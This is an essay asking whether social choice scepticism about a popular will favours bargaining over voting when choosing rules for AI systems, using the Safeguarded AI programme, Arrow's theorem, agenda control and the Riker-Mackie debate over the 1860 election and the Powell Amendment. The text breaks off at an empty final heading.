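# Does social choice scepticism about the popular will favour bargaining over voting for AI rules?

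## Voting, bargaining and the choice of rules for AI

Social choice theory studies methods for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and much of it concerns voting. Bargaining theory, a related branch of economics, studies how parties with conflicting interests might share the gains from an agreement. Both apply to AI because people disagree about what an AI system may do, and somebody has to write the rule it follows. The designers could put the rule to a vote, or they could ask each party how much it stands to gain or lose under each possible rule and use a formula to choose a compromise.

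The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that voting cannot reveal what the people want, since majorities can contradict one another and the winner may depend on who arranged the ballot. If he was right, a rule for AI that rests on a vote has a weaker claim to obedience than its supporters think. This favours bargaining only if bargaining is less open to the same objections, which is far from obvious.

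### Why a formal specification forces the choice

Engineers who want a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe have to state exactly what they are proving. They can't postpone a disagreement about harm the way legislators can, by passing a law with the word "harm" in it and leaving the hard cases to the courts.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around guarantees of this sort. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states formally what the system must not do, or how much risk is acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification and produces a proof, or at least an upper bound on the probability of failure. This guarantee is only as good as the world model. The first condition in their definition is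 that the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". That leaves open what to do if people still disagree after deliberating.

People may disagree about things as basic as what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. If the rule forbids only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, engineers need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system instead. A measurable proxy for harm may match ordinary judgement well enough until a capable system starts optimising for it, at which point the two can stop matching. The word "harm" is also vague, and in edge cases people dispute whether anyone was harmed at all. Better engineering may help with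 prediction and measurement, but it will not settle whether a refusal that leaves a patient without advice counts as harm.

Writing several specifications does not avoid the choice when those specifications conflict. The framework allows either a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, though Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this because a single adequate specification is so hard to write, not because people disagree. If the system must satisfy every specification in the set, and one party's requires an answer where another's forbids it, no system can comply. With a distribution, somebody has to set the weights, which means deciding how much each party's view counts.

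The framework does have one advantage, which is that outsiders such as regulators and the public can inspect a written specification and challenge its assumptions. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a small number of people currently make many of the consequential choices in AI development, and that stakeholders' preferences are usually weighed against each other implicitly or not at all. They find such choices throughout development, from whether to use AI for a task to the training data, the objectives and the behaviour of the finished system, and they count the public at large among the stakeholders. A developer who declines to choose a method for combining preferences still builds a system that favours some of them.

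### ARIA's call for "quantitative bargaining solutions"

In October 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, issued *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals on the social side of its £59m programme of the same name. The programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would check the behaviour of other AI systems against a formal specification. The call offered £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It listed tools for public deliberation as one open problem. Another was which "social choice mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. One suggestion was to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to explore the policies under which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and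 then find the one that "implements the bargaining solution". ARIA did not define "bargaining solution", and it named both voting and bargaining without ranking them.

The agency funded six teams. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project on deliberation, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, and one on aggregating safety preferences, led by the social choice theorist Markus Brill. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so paying a dedicated team to develop the programme's own machine learning no longer seemed worth much. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved the £18m for machine learning into tools for formal modelling and proof. She judged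 timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and put cybersecurity first among the applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann still lists quantitative bargaining solutions among the programme's interests, now with the added difficulty that information about people's preferences may be partial or uncertain. In early December 2026, however, the only open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was for cybersecurity. The page did not list a £1m follow-up call on societal impacts that ARIA had expected to launch around late 2026.

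Brill's project has produced an answer on the voting side. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill, ask which options a society should consent to when each person reports a value for every option and says which are acceptable. They exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it would leave a cohesive minority disproportionately worse off, or if a decisively better one is available. They assume that people answer truthfully. They also note that majority comparisons can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

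### Three groups and a medical assistant

Among the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is an AI that diagnoses disease and gives medical advice. Their specification for it covers precise diagnosis and effective treatment recommendations. It leaves out whether a patient may have the advice without a clinician's approval, and on that point people could easily split. Suppose there are three candidate rules:

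- X: the AI refuses to give medical advice.
- Y: the AI answers, with warnings.
- Z: the AI answers after a clinician has signed off.

Three groups of equal size, G1, G2 and G3, rank them as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X | Y | Z |
| G2 | Y | Z | X |
| G3 | Z | X | Y |

The arithmetic does not depend on the groups' motives, but plausible ones are easy to imagine. G1 wants no machine in medicine, but if there must be one, it prefers plain warnings to a hurried signature that makes bad advice look safe. G2 wants quick access but would rather wait than get nothing. G3 trusts clinicians and thinks no advice is better than unchecked advice.

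G1 and G3 prefer X to Y, so two thirds of the people would rather have the AI refuse than answer with warnings. G1 and G2 prefer Y to Z, and G2 and G3 prefer Z to X. This is a majority cycle, and it arises even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Every option loses to some other, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. Condorcet wrote about the problem in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 extends it to a large class of methods for combining rankings.

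Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, builds the same pattern out of three policies on a war. He warns against the common mistake of treating such a cycle, which is a fact about what people prefer, as a prediction that the rule will keep changing. Even if a regulator adopted Y and never reopened the question, a majority would still prefer X.

No method that uses only the rankings, and treats the groups alike and the options alike, can single out one rule here. The table stays the same if X, Y and Z are renamed Y, Z and X, and G1, G2 and G3 are renamed G2, G3 and G1.

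The newer methods do not help either, at least if each group accepts its top two options and rejects its last. Two thirds of the people then approve of each option, so all three pass a majority threshold. Dong and colleagues also define a veto for minorities, in proportion to their size, but in its basic form it blocks none of the three. They prefer a version in which a minority's power to block an option grows as approval of that option falls. A group that rejects an option can block it if the group's size, divided by the number of people who accept the option, exceeds the share of options that the group does not rank above it. G2 rejects X and is half as large as the two groups that accept it. G2 ranks two of the three options above X, which leaves a share of one third. One half exceeds one third, so G2 can block X. By the same calculation, G3 can block Y and G1 can block Z, which leaves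 no option.

They set out to identify what is permissible and leave the final selection to a later stage, so this is not a defect in their work. But the medical assistant needs one rule, which has to come from a tie-break, an agenda, or information that the rankings leave out.

### What a bargaining solution is

Riker criticised the idea of a popular will, a collective preference that belongs to the people as a whole and that voting is supposed to reveal. He used "populism" for the view that what the people want, as shown by voting, ought to be policy. This has little to do with the word's everyday political sense. The idea of a popular will is still current. Ammann hopes for specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". If reflection leaves G1, G2 and G3 with the rankings above, no rule fits that description better than the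 other two.

Bargaining theory starts from parties with separate interests and does not need a collective preference. It does need richer information about each party, namely cardinal utilities, which are numbers that record how strongly a party prefers each option as well as the order. G1 might give X, Y and Z the numbers 10, 9 and 0, or it might give them 10, 1 and 0. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a ballot that records only order would not show the difference. With the first set of numbers G1 would be fairly happy with warnings, but with the second it would mind them nearly as much as clinician sign-off.

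The theory then requires a feasible set, meaning the outcomes open to the bargainers, each described by its utility to every party. In the medical case, the three rules supply three outcomes. Mixtures would add more, such as a rule that has the AI refuse questions about drug doses and answer the rest with warnings. Finally, the theory requires a default, or disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Here it might be that no medical assistant goes into service, or that the developer does as it likes. The theory takes the default as given rather than determining which of these it should be.

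A bargaining solution is a formula that picks an outcome, given the feasible set and the default. Its defenders usually justify it by axioms, general conditions that any reasonable compromise ought to meet. The best-known bargaining solution is the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default.

Despite its name, axiomatic bargaining is a calculation from stated utilities, which a computer can run without anyone making offers, bluffing, learning what the other side cares about or walking out. ARIA was largely interested in the calculation, since the outputs it hoped for included algorithms that software could call on when handling world models and safety specifications. The usual reasons for respecting a negotiated deal therefore do not carry over automatically. People who receive the result of a Nash calculation have not consented to it, as negotiators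 who agree on a compromise have, unless they agreed to the method beforehand.

### From the weakness of voting to the case for bargaining

Spelled out, the argument that leads from Riker to a bargaining formula has three steps:

1. Voting outcomes are arbitrary.
2. Arbitrary outcomes cannot give rules authority.
3. Bargaining outcomes are not arbitrary.

An outcome is "arbitrary" here if it depends on something other than what people want, such as the order in which the options came up, so that the same preferences could have produced a different rule. The medical example shows that this can happen. How often it happens is an empirical question, and the example gives no evidence about it because its three groups and their symmetrical opinions are invented.

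The second step is a moral claim, and it assumes that votes are binding because they reveal the popular will. On that view, a vote that does not reveal the popular will has no authority. Someone who thinks votes are binding because everyone had an equal say, or because the losers can try again in a later vote, has no reason to accept the step.

The comparison with bargaining depends entirely on the third step, which even a successful attack on voting does not support. The third step must also pass the same test as the first. If two respectable bargaining formulas give different rules for the medical assistant, or if one formula gives different rules under different defaults, then bargaining too could have produced another result from the same preferences. Even a method that passes this test may lack authority. For example, a formula that always selects G1's favourite depends only on preferences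 and never produces a cycle, but G2 and G3 would have no reason to accept it.

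## Riker's case that voting reveals no popular will

Riker made his case in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), which tests theories of democracy against the mathematics of voting. Populists, in his sense, believe that what the people want ought to be policy and that the people are free when their wishes are law. Both beliefs assume that "what the people want" refers to something and that a vote can find it. Riker thought the phrase usually refers to nothing, and he wrote, in a passage that Ingham quotes, that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

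The political scientist Keith Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, separates two claims in Riker's book that are easy to confuse. The first is that no unique popular will exists, because different voting rules can turn the same preferences into different decisions and nothing outside the rules settles which decision is the people's own. The second is that people can manipulate every voting rule, and nobody can tell a manipulated result from an honest one. This was Riker's answer to a more modest populist, who might admit that no rule is uniquely correct but say that once a community has adopted a rule, its results count as the popular will.

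Both claims concern preferences. Riker also described an older idea, associated with Rousseau, that the general will is the objectively correct common interest and citizens find it by voting on what is good for everyone. Dowding points out that Riker then moved on without really attacking it. Mathematical results give this idea more support, at least in the simplest case. Patty and Penn (2015) explain in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* that Condorcet proved that if a question has two possible answers, and voters judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Whether warnings reduce the harm done by a medical assistant may be a question of that sort, but whether a patient should have to wait for a clinician's signature depends at least partly on what people want.

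### The same voters, three winners

Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | A | B | C |
| 17 | A | C | B |
| 32 | B | C | A |
| 13 | C | A | B |
| 19 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, so A wins with 36, against 32 each for B and C. If the voters compare the options in pairs, B beats both A and C, each by 51 to 49, so B is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Under that method C wins with 113 points, to 102 for B and 85 for A.

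Nobody has changed their mind between these counts or lied on a ballot, and there is no majority cycle. Riker imagined an omniscient observer, Zeus, who knows every voter's true tastes. Even Zeus, he wrote, cannot predict the social choice unless he also knows the method of counting (quoted in Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014, *Empirical social choice*). Riker also gave a real example, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft and different counting methods produced different winners from the same rankings.

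Some voting methods may be better than others, but that doesn't settle whether B or C should win. Plurality looks poor here because it picks A, which 51 of the 100 voters put last. Ruling it out still leaves B and C. A defender of B can say that a majority prefers it to each rival, but a defender of C can answer that those majorities are two votes wide, and that 30 people put B last while only 19 put C last.

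The political theorist Gerry Mackie gives a sharper version of the dispute in *Democracy Defended*. Of 100 voters, 51 rank the options A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 14 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others head to head, though 49 voters rank it last. The Borda count elects B, which nobody ranks last. People can argue for either result, but they can't check which one matches the popular will, because no one can observe a popular will without using some method of counting. This is the core of Riker's claim about existence, and it doesn't depend on cycles or dishonest voters.

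### What Arrow proved

The example leaves open whether a better method might escape the trouble. Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, with ties allowed, and asked for five things. In Patty and Penn's version they are:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone ranks x above y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
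- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on what anyone thinks of z.
- **Transitivity.** If the collective ranking puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then it puts x at least as high as z.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

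Arrow proved that with at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates transitivity, as in the earlier example of the three groups and the medical assistant. The Borda count violates independence. In the 100-voter example, if the 13 people who rank C, A, B come to dislike A and switch to C, B, A, they still prefer C to B, so nobody has changed their mind between those two. But B gains 13 points and overtakes C, by 115 to 113.

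Independence is the least obvious of the conditions, and most of the debate is about whether to keep it. Patty and Penn note that without it, a voter might change the collective ranking of x and y by misreporting an opinion about z. Mackie would drop it because he thinks a voting method should take account of how many ballots rank an option last, as the Borda count does.

Dowding adapts an example of Mackie's to show that Borda points can be an unreliable measure of how strongly voters feel, because they also depend on the number of options. Five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. From a list of six, the business school members all prefer beer to coffee, but the Borda count picks coffee by 40 points to 25 because the theologians put beer last. If the caterer adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, and the theologians rank all four below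 beer, beer wins by 61 to 56, even though the theologians want beer no more than they did before.

Arrow's theorem is about how a rule behaves across all possible sets of rankings. It does not show that any particular election contains a cycle, or that cycles are common. For the 100 voters, pairwise majorities produce the collective ranking B, C, A, with no cycle. The theorem also does not determine which condition to drop. Relaxing transitivity so that it forbids only cycles is of limited help, because some individual can then veto certain decisions, according to Patty and Penn. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it leaves open what a method could do with strengths of preference that are comparable between people.

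Arrow's theorem doesn't mention a popular will. Getting from it to Riker's conclusion requires a further premise, either that a popular will would be a collective ranking that meets all five conditions, or that the rules that break a condition have equally good claims to express it. A populist can resist this step by defending one rule and accepting that it breaks a condition. Dowding thinks there can be good reasons to prefer one method to another, but he doubts whether any such reason shows that the preferred method measures something called the general will.

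### Agenda control

The modest populist picks a rule and sticks to it. In the medical example, suppose a regulator puts two of the three options to a vote, then puts the winner against the third, and everyone votes honestly. As before, two-thirds majorities prefer X (refusal) to Y (warnings), Y to Z (clinician sign-off), and Z to X. There are three possible orders, depending on which pair is voted on first.

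| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| X against Z | Z | Z against Y | Y |

Whichever option enters last wins by two to one, so whoever controls which options are considered, and in what order, can choose the result. This power is called agenda control. The voters might never suspect that it was used, because they see only two decisive majorities. Each order leaves out one of the three possible comparisons, always the one the winner would have lost.

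Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, calls this the amendment procedure and notes that some parliaments use it with the status quo always in the final vote. This order favours the status quo. He also notes that the procedure takes n − 1 votes for n options, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, so the gap widens as n grows.

A Condorcet winner, if one exists, protects against this kind of control, because it wins wherever it enters as long as people vote honestly. But someone who can add options can still interfere in other ways, as the caterer did with the longer drinks list. Nurmi gives an example for plurality rule. If four voters put a first and three put c first, a supporter of c can introduce an option d that appeals to two of the four, and c then wins with three votes.

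### Votes on more than one dimension

Condorcet winners are easy to find when options lie on a single line and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite point then beats every other option. If the only question about the medical assistant were how strictly clinicians should review its advice, there would be no cycle to exploit.

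This can fail when a vote covers two questions at once. Suppose the rule sets how detailed the advice is and how strictly clinicians review it, each on a scale from 0 to 40. G1 wants little of either and would choose (10, 10). G2 wants detailed advice and would choose (30, 10). G3 wants strict review and would choose (10, 30). Each group prefers whichever rule is closer to its ideal.

There is no Condorcet winner here. The three ideals form the corners of a triangle. If a rule is not on the side joining the ideals of G1 and G2, the nearest point on that side is closer to both ideals, so the two groups can vote together for that point instead. The same is true of the other two pairs. A rule that no majority could defeat would have to lie on all three sides, and no point does.

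Now suppose the regulator starts from a compromise at (15, 15) and an official proposes three changes in turn.

| Rule | Distance from G1's ideal | Distance from G2's ideal | Distance from G3's ideal | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 15) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | – |
| (15, 6) | 6.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | G1 and G2 |
| (5, 7) | 5.8 | 25.2 | 23.5 | G1 and G3 |
| (30, 30) | 28.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | G2 and G3 |

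Every change wins two thirds of the vote, and the last rule is worse for all three groups than the one they started with.

Richard McKelvey proved a general theorem in the 1970s about when someone who knows everyone's preferences and controls the agenda can lead honest voters from any option to any other. In Nurmi's summary, it applies when options form a space of several dimensions, voters have continuous utility functions over that space, and the core is empty, which here means that every option loses to some other by majority vote. Norman Schofield's results show that with enough dimensions the core is typically empty and majority cycles run densely through the space. Ingham points out that with single-peaked preferences over several dimensions, a Condorcet winner may exist, but an arbitrarily small change in voters' preferences can destroy it.

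Riker relied heavily on these results, and added that politicians can upset a settled majority by raising a new issue that divides it. But the results depend heavily on their assumptions. The official in the example has to know all three ideals and be free to propose anything, and the voters must consider only the proposal in front of them. G1 votes for the first two changes and ends up four times as far from its ideal as it began. If it had foreseen this, it would have voted against the first change. According to Dowding, much of the later research in Riker's own tradition is about how institutions prevent such outcomes.

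### Strategic voting

Voters who do look ahead may have reason to vote against their true preferences. If X faces Y first and the winner faces Z, honest voting ends in Z, which G1 likes least. But if G1 votes for Y in the first round, Y beats X and then Z, both times with the support of G1 and G2, and G1 gets its second choice instead of its third. G3 can't prevent this, because it was already voting for X in the first round.

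Whoever sets the agenda still has power when voters look ahead, but has to use it differently. If all three groups look ahead, the option that enters last loses to whichever option would beat it head-to-head. If G3 put Z last in the hope of getting Z, it would end up with Y, the option it likes least. To get Z, it would have to put X last.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one winner for every possible set of voters' rankings and allows at least three options to win. Either such a rule always elects one particular voter's favourite, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Riker concluded that either power is concentrated in society or people can manipulate any voting system.

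The theorem covers only methods that always pick exactly one winner, and many real methods allow ties. Nurmi reports finding that the otherwise plausible methods that allow ties can be manipulated too. Dowding mentions an exception, in which officials draw one ballot at random and elect its top option. Nobody gains by lying under this method, but few people would want to choose a medical rule that way. More important for Riker's purposes, the theorem guarantees only that some set of rankings gives somebody a reason to lie. It doesn't establish how often such rankings occur or whether that voter would notice.

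Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that a chance to manipulate is hard to notice, because a successful manipulator generally needs to know everyone else's preferences as well as how the method works. In the example of the 100 voters, C wins the Borda count when everyone votes honestly, but the 32 people who rank B, C, A would rather have B. If 12 of them falsely submit B, A, C, then C drops to 101 points, A rises to 97, and B wins with 102. If only 11 do it, B and C tie. If 18 or more do it, A wins, which is the worst result for all 32. Nurmi is right that the Borda count tempts voters easily, since they need only know which option is their favourite's toughest rival. But to succeed here, between 12 and 16 people must manipulate, and they need a good idea of the totals.

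Dowding and van Hees also deny that all strategic voting is insincere. They would count G1's vote for Y as sincere, because G1 votes for Y in order to get Y, much as somebody who can't afford champagne buys beer. By that standard, the 12 voters who rank A above C are not voting sincerely, because A is the outcome they want least.

This false ranking elects B, which is also the Condorcet winner. Whether those 12 people defeated the popular will or carried it out therefore depends on which counting method one already thought right. An official looking at the 100 ballots would find nothing odd, since B, A, C is an ordinary ranking.

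### "Arbitrary" and "meaningless"

Riker called voting outcomes arbitrary and meaningless, and both words are easy to misread. Dowding stresses that "arbitrary" does not mean random, or even unpredictable. If the three groups vote honestly, anyone who knows their rankings and the order of the votes can predict the medical rule with certainty. The result is still arbitrary because it depends on the order.

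Even so, the word covers a stronger and a weaker complaint. Dowding explains it at one point as meaning that the result cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, and at another as meaning that the result does not necessarily reflect their sincere preferences. Under the weaker complaint, the result may still reflect preferences most of the time.

"Meaningless" is even less precise. Nurmi finds three things that Riker could mean by it: the supposedly best option turns out to be no better than some other; voters may do better by hiding their true opinions; or the winner depends on the order of the votes. A vote can have one of these faults without having all three. In the example with 100 voters, honest pairwise voting elects B in any order, but the voters who want C could still try to stop B by voting strategically. The medical example has all three faults when X is put against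 Y first and Z comes last.

Even a manipulated vote carries some information, so it isn't meaningless in the everyday sense. When G1 votes strategically and Y beats Z in the final round, an observer can infer that most people prefer Y to Z. With two options left and no further vote to come, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. But the observer can't conclude that the people want Y, since a majority would rather have X.

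### From some manipulated votes to all votes

Riker's claim about detecting manipulation goes further than the theorems. He thought strategic voting was probably commonplace, and that agenda manipulation was frequent but impossible to identify. In his view, manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated, and the rest are "meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

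Mackie's earlier essay *All Men Are Liars* sets out this argument. Observers see votes and must infer the preferences behind them. Any single vote might be manipulated without detection, so, the argument goes, nobody can infer preferences from votes taken as a whole. Mackie accepts that any single vote might be manipulated but denies that the conclusion follows. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which any one of the banknotes in someone's pocket may have the highest serial number, but they can't all have it.

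The banknotes show that the inference is invalid, but they don't quite settle the matter, since it is logically possible that every vote is manipulated. Mackie's better argument is that people can recognise that votes sometimes misrepresent preferences only because they know of cases where votes represent them accurately. Somebody who saw a single set of ballots, and knew nothing else about the voters, would have no basis for suspecting that the ballots differed from what the voters wanted. In practice, people can also draw on other votes on similar questions, public argument and ordinary experience of other people. Riker relied on such evidence himself whenever he identified a case of manipulation. Dowding reports Mackie's further point that a manipulator needs a fair idea of what people want, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such knowledge is unavailable.

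The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, attributes Riker's mistake to professional habit. A mathematician has either proved a result or not, and Caplan says Riker treated knowledge of public opinion the same way, as if anything short of certainty were worthless. Caplan would like to believe that it is meaningless to call Social Security popular in the United States, but his best guess is that the program is popular.

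If manipulation changes one result in ten and nobody can tell which, someone who knows nothing else about a particular result should be 90 per cent confident that honest voting would have produced it, so the result still provides a good deal of information. If manipulation changed nine in ten, that confidence should fall to 10 per cent, and Riker's language would be about right. The inference therefore depends on how often manipulation succeeds, which cannot be worked out from the possibility theorems.

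Riker sometimes put the point more carefully. In a passage that Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, he wrote that the social choice is "sometimes" as much a product of imperfect methods as of what people truly want, and that we usually don't know for sure when this happens. These claims are hard to dispute, but they don't support the conclusion that all voting is meaningless.

Dowding agrees that Riker at times reasons as if uncertainty about one vote made every vote uncertain. He compares this to arguing that because he is not sure what his wife just said, he can never be sure what she has just said. But he thinks Riker's main claim survives. A ballot lists a few options, usually ones some party or official was willing to put forward, and people choose among them partly on the basis of what can win. If the popular will depends on everyone's sincere ranking of every possible policy, no vote reveals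 it. This is true, but secret manipulation has little to do with it, and no ballot could meet that standard. Dowding wonders whether it is a Pyrrhic victory.

The claim about existence does not depend on any of this. Zeus already knows every sincere preference, so better evidence about voters would not help him. He would still need a counting method to choose among A, B and C, and in the medical example pairwise majorities would produce no winner.

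## Mackie's reply that cycles are rare and manipulation is limited

How much a vote reveals depends on how often cycles and manipulation distort the result, and Riker thought they did so very often. Kurrild-Klitgaard summarises Riker as holding that majority cycles are almost universal, and that observers miss them because they rarely know how everyone ranks all the options. Gerry Mackie wrote *Democracy Defended* (2003) as a direct reply. He accepts Arrow's theorem and the related results as mathematics. They describe what could happen under some set of preferences, but he thinks real electorates seldom have such preferences.

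Mackie re-examined every published example of cycling that he considered serious, and concluded that almost all were mistaken and that none was a reason to worry about democracy. Dowding counts eight of the 18 chapters in Mackie's book as devoted to showing that manipulation is rare. He also reports a taunt from critics that Riker's school had searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and found only a dozen or so cases of agenda manipulation. Two of Riker's best-known examples are the 1860 presidential election and a 1956 school bill.

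### The election of 1860

Four candidates ran for president. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, won just under 40 per cent of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas, a northern Democrat, won 29 per cent, John Breckinridge, a pro-slavery southern Democrat, won 18 per cent, and John Bell, whose party avoided the slavery question, won 13 per cent. Mackie's chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation* (2003) sets out Riker's account of the election before arguing against it. In Riker's account, northern Whigs had been looking since the 1840s for an issue that would split the Democrats, and Lincoln's victory was the last and most successful of their attempts to create a cycle.

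Voters in 1860 marked only a first choice, and there were hardly any opinion polls, so Riker had to estimate the rest of each ranking. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, reprinted his estimates and compared them with the average estimate of 13 historians of the period. The two sets of rankings give the following pairwise results for Lincoln, Douglas and Bell. Breckinridge loses to all three in both sets.

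| Contest | Riker's estimates | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln against Bell | Lincoln, 54–46 | Bell, 52–48 |
| Bell against Douglas | Bell, 52–48 | Douglas, 58–42 |
| Douglas against Lincoln | Douglas, 54–46 | Douglas, 58–42 |

Riker's column is a cycle. In the historians' column, Douglas is the Condorcet winner. (Tabarrok and Spector describe some of these contests as closer than this, but these are the margins that their printed rankings imply, once one corrects a misprinted label. Why Do Math's *Electing a Single Candidate by the Instant Runoff Procedure* also has Douglas beating Lincoln by 54 to 46 on Riker's figures.)

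The disagreement is mostly about whom Lincoln's supporters liked second best. In Riker's figures, about 76 per cent of them ranked Bell second, while in the historians' figures 47 per cent did and the rest chose Douglas. Mackie thinks Riker put far too many of them behind Bell, and, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008) notes, the cycle disappears without that assumption. If everything else in Riker's estimate stayed the same, Douglas would overtake Bell, and so beat every other candidate, if Bell's share of those second choices fell only slightly, to below about 72 per cent.

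The historians' figures are educated guesses too. Tabarrok and Spector wrote to 100 historians and got 13 usable answers. But Riker needed his guess to be nearly right, and that guess depends on a number nobody ever measured.

Riker's other charge, that the result depended on the voting method, is stronger. On both sets of rankings, most voters preferred Douglas to Lincoln. Mackie's chapter *Antebellum politics concluded* (2003) lists five methods that would have elected Douglas: pairwise comparison, the Borda count, approval voting with two votes each, a vote against one's least favourite candidate, and a runoff. Mackie blames plurality rule and the electoral college. Plurality rule ignored the many voters who preferred Douglas to Lincoln but voted for somebody else. Tabarrok and Spector point out that Lincoln would have won the electoral college even if all his opponents' votes had gone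 to one man. Mackie says that advocates of democracy have no obligation to defend this system.

That fairly answers the claim that all voting is arbitrary, but it is less comforting to people who live under plurality rule. On Riker's rankings the better methods disagree too, since the Borda count elects Douglas but Bell wins if every voter approves of exactly two candidates. So this charge also depends partly on what Lincoln's supporters thought of Bell.

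### The Powell Amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to fund school construction. Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to forbid racial segregation in areas that took the money. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the amendment had killed a bill that a majority wanted.

His argument needs three groups, none of them a majority, with preferences something like these:

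| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern supporters of school aid | Plain bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Northern supporters of school aid | Amended bill | Plain bill | No bill |
| Opponents of school aid | No bill | Amended bill | Plain bill |

The majority preferences may have formed a natural cycle, in which the plain bill beat no bill, the amended bill beat the plain one, and no bill beat the amended one. The opponents of aid might instead have preferred the plain bill to the amended one and voted for the amendment only to wreck the bill. In that case there was no cycle, and strategic voting defeated the plain bill, which was the Condorcet winner. According to Mackie's chapter *Assuming irrational actors* (2003), Riker first offered both explanations and later dropped the natural cycle.

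Either way, the northern supporters could have saved the plain bill, their second choice, by voting against the amendment. Riker thought they didn't because their constituents would not have stood for it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins (*In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*) think legislators often face this difficulty, because it is hard to explain to constituents why they voted against a popular cause in order to help it later. Mackie replies that when the same question came up in 1957, the same legislators did vote strategically against the desegregation amendment.

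Others doubted that southern Democrats had ever supported the plain bill. Roll calls could not settle this, because the House never voted on the plain bill against no bill. But Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues later found the party whips' counts of how members expected to vote on that choice. Enough southern Democrats were in favour, or leaning that way, for the plain bill to have passed easily. This is better evidence than either Riker or Mackie had, and it supports Riker on the main point. It does not answer the objections to his explanation of why the northerners couldn't respond. Perhaps the amendment did kill the bill in 1956, and the bill's supporters had learned from that defeat by the following year.

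Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched House roll calls from 1953 to 2004 for bills that failed after the House had amended them. They found only five that the amendments seemed to have actually killed, four of them new to scholars. However, a search of roll calls can't find options that never reached a vote. Kurrild-Klitgaard mentions that during President Clinton's impeachment, House leaders refused a vote on an alternative they knew would pass. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), Mackie proposes equal access to the agenda as the remedy for this sort of agenda control.

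Some of Riker's other cases look much weaker. The Wilmot Proviso of 1846 was an amendment to an appropriation bill. It would have banned slavery in land that the United States hoped to acquire from Mexico. Riker found a cycle among the status quo, the original bill and the amended bill. Mackie's chapter on the Proviso (2003) shows that Riker misread the vote in the congressional record, and that a correct reading contains no cycle. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote in an endorsement of Mackie's book that Riker's stories fail in almost every case.

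Dowding agrees that this history is the finest part of the book, but he points out that Mackie leaves out an awkward case. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine influenced a flying club's choice of aircraft by designing the agenda for its vote. Mackie sets the episode aside because he finds it distasteful, which Dowding rightly thinks is a poor reason. Dowding concludes from the episode that manipulation works best when one side knows much more than the other. An AI developer that privately surveyed its stakeholders and then decided which rules to put to a vote would have this kind of advantage.

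### How often majorities cycle

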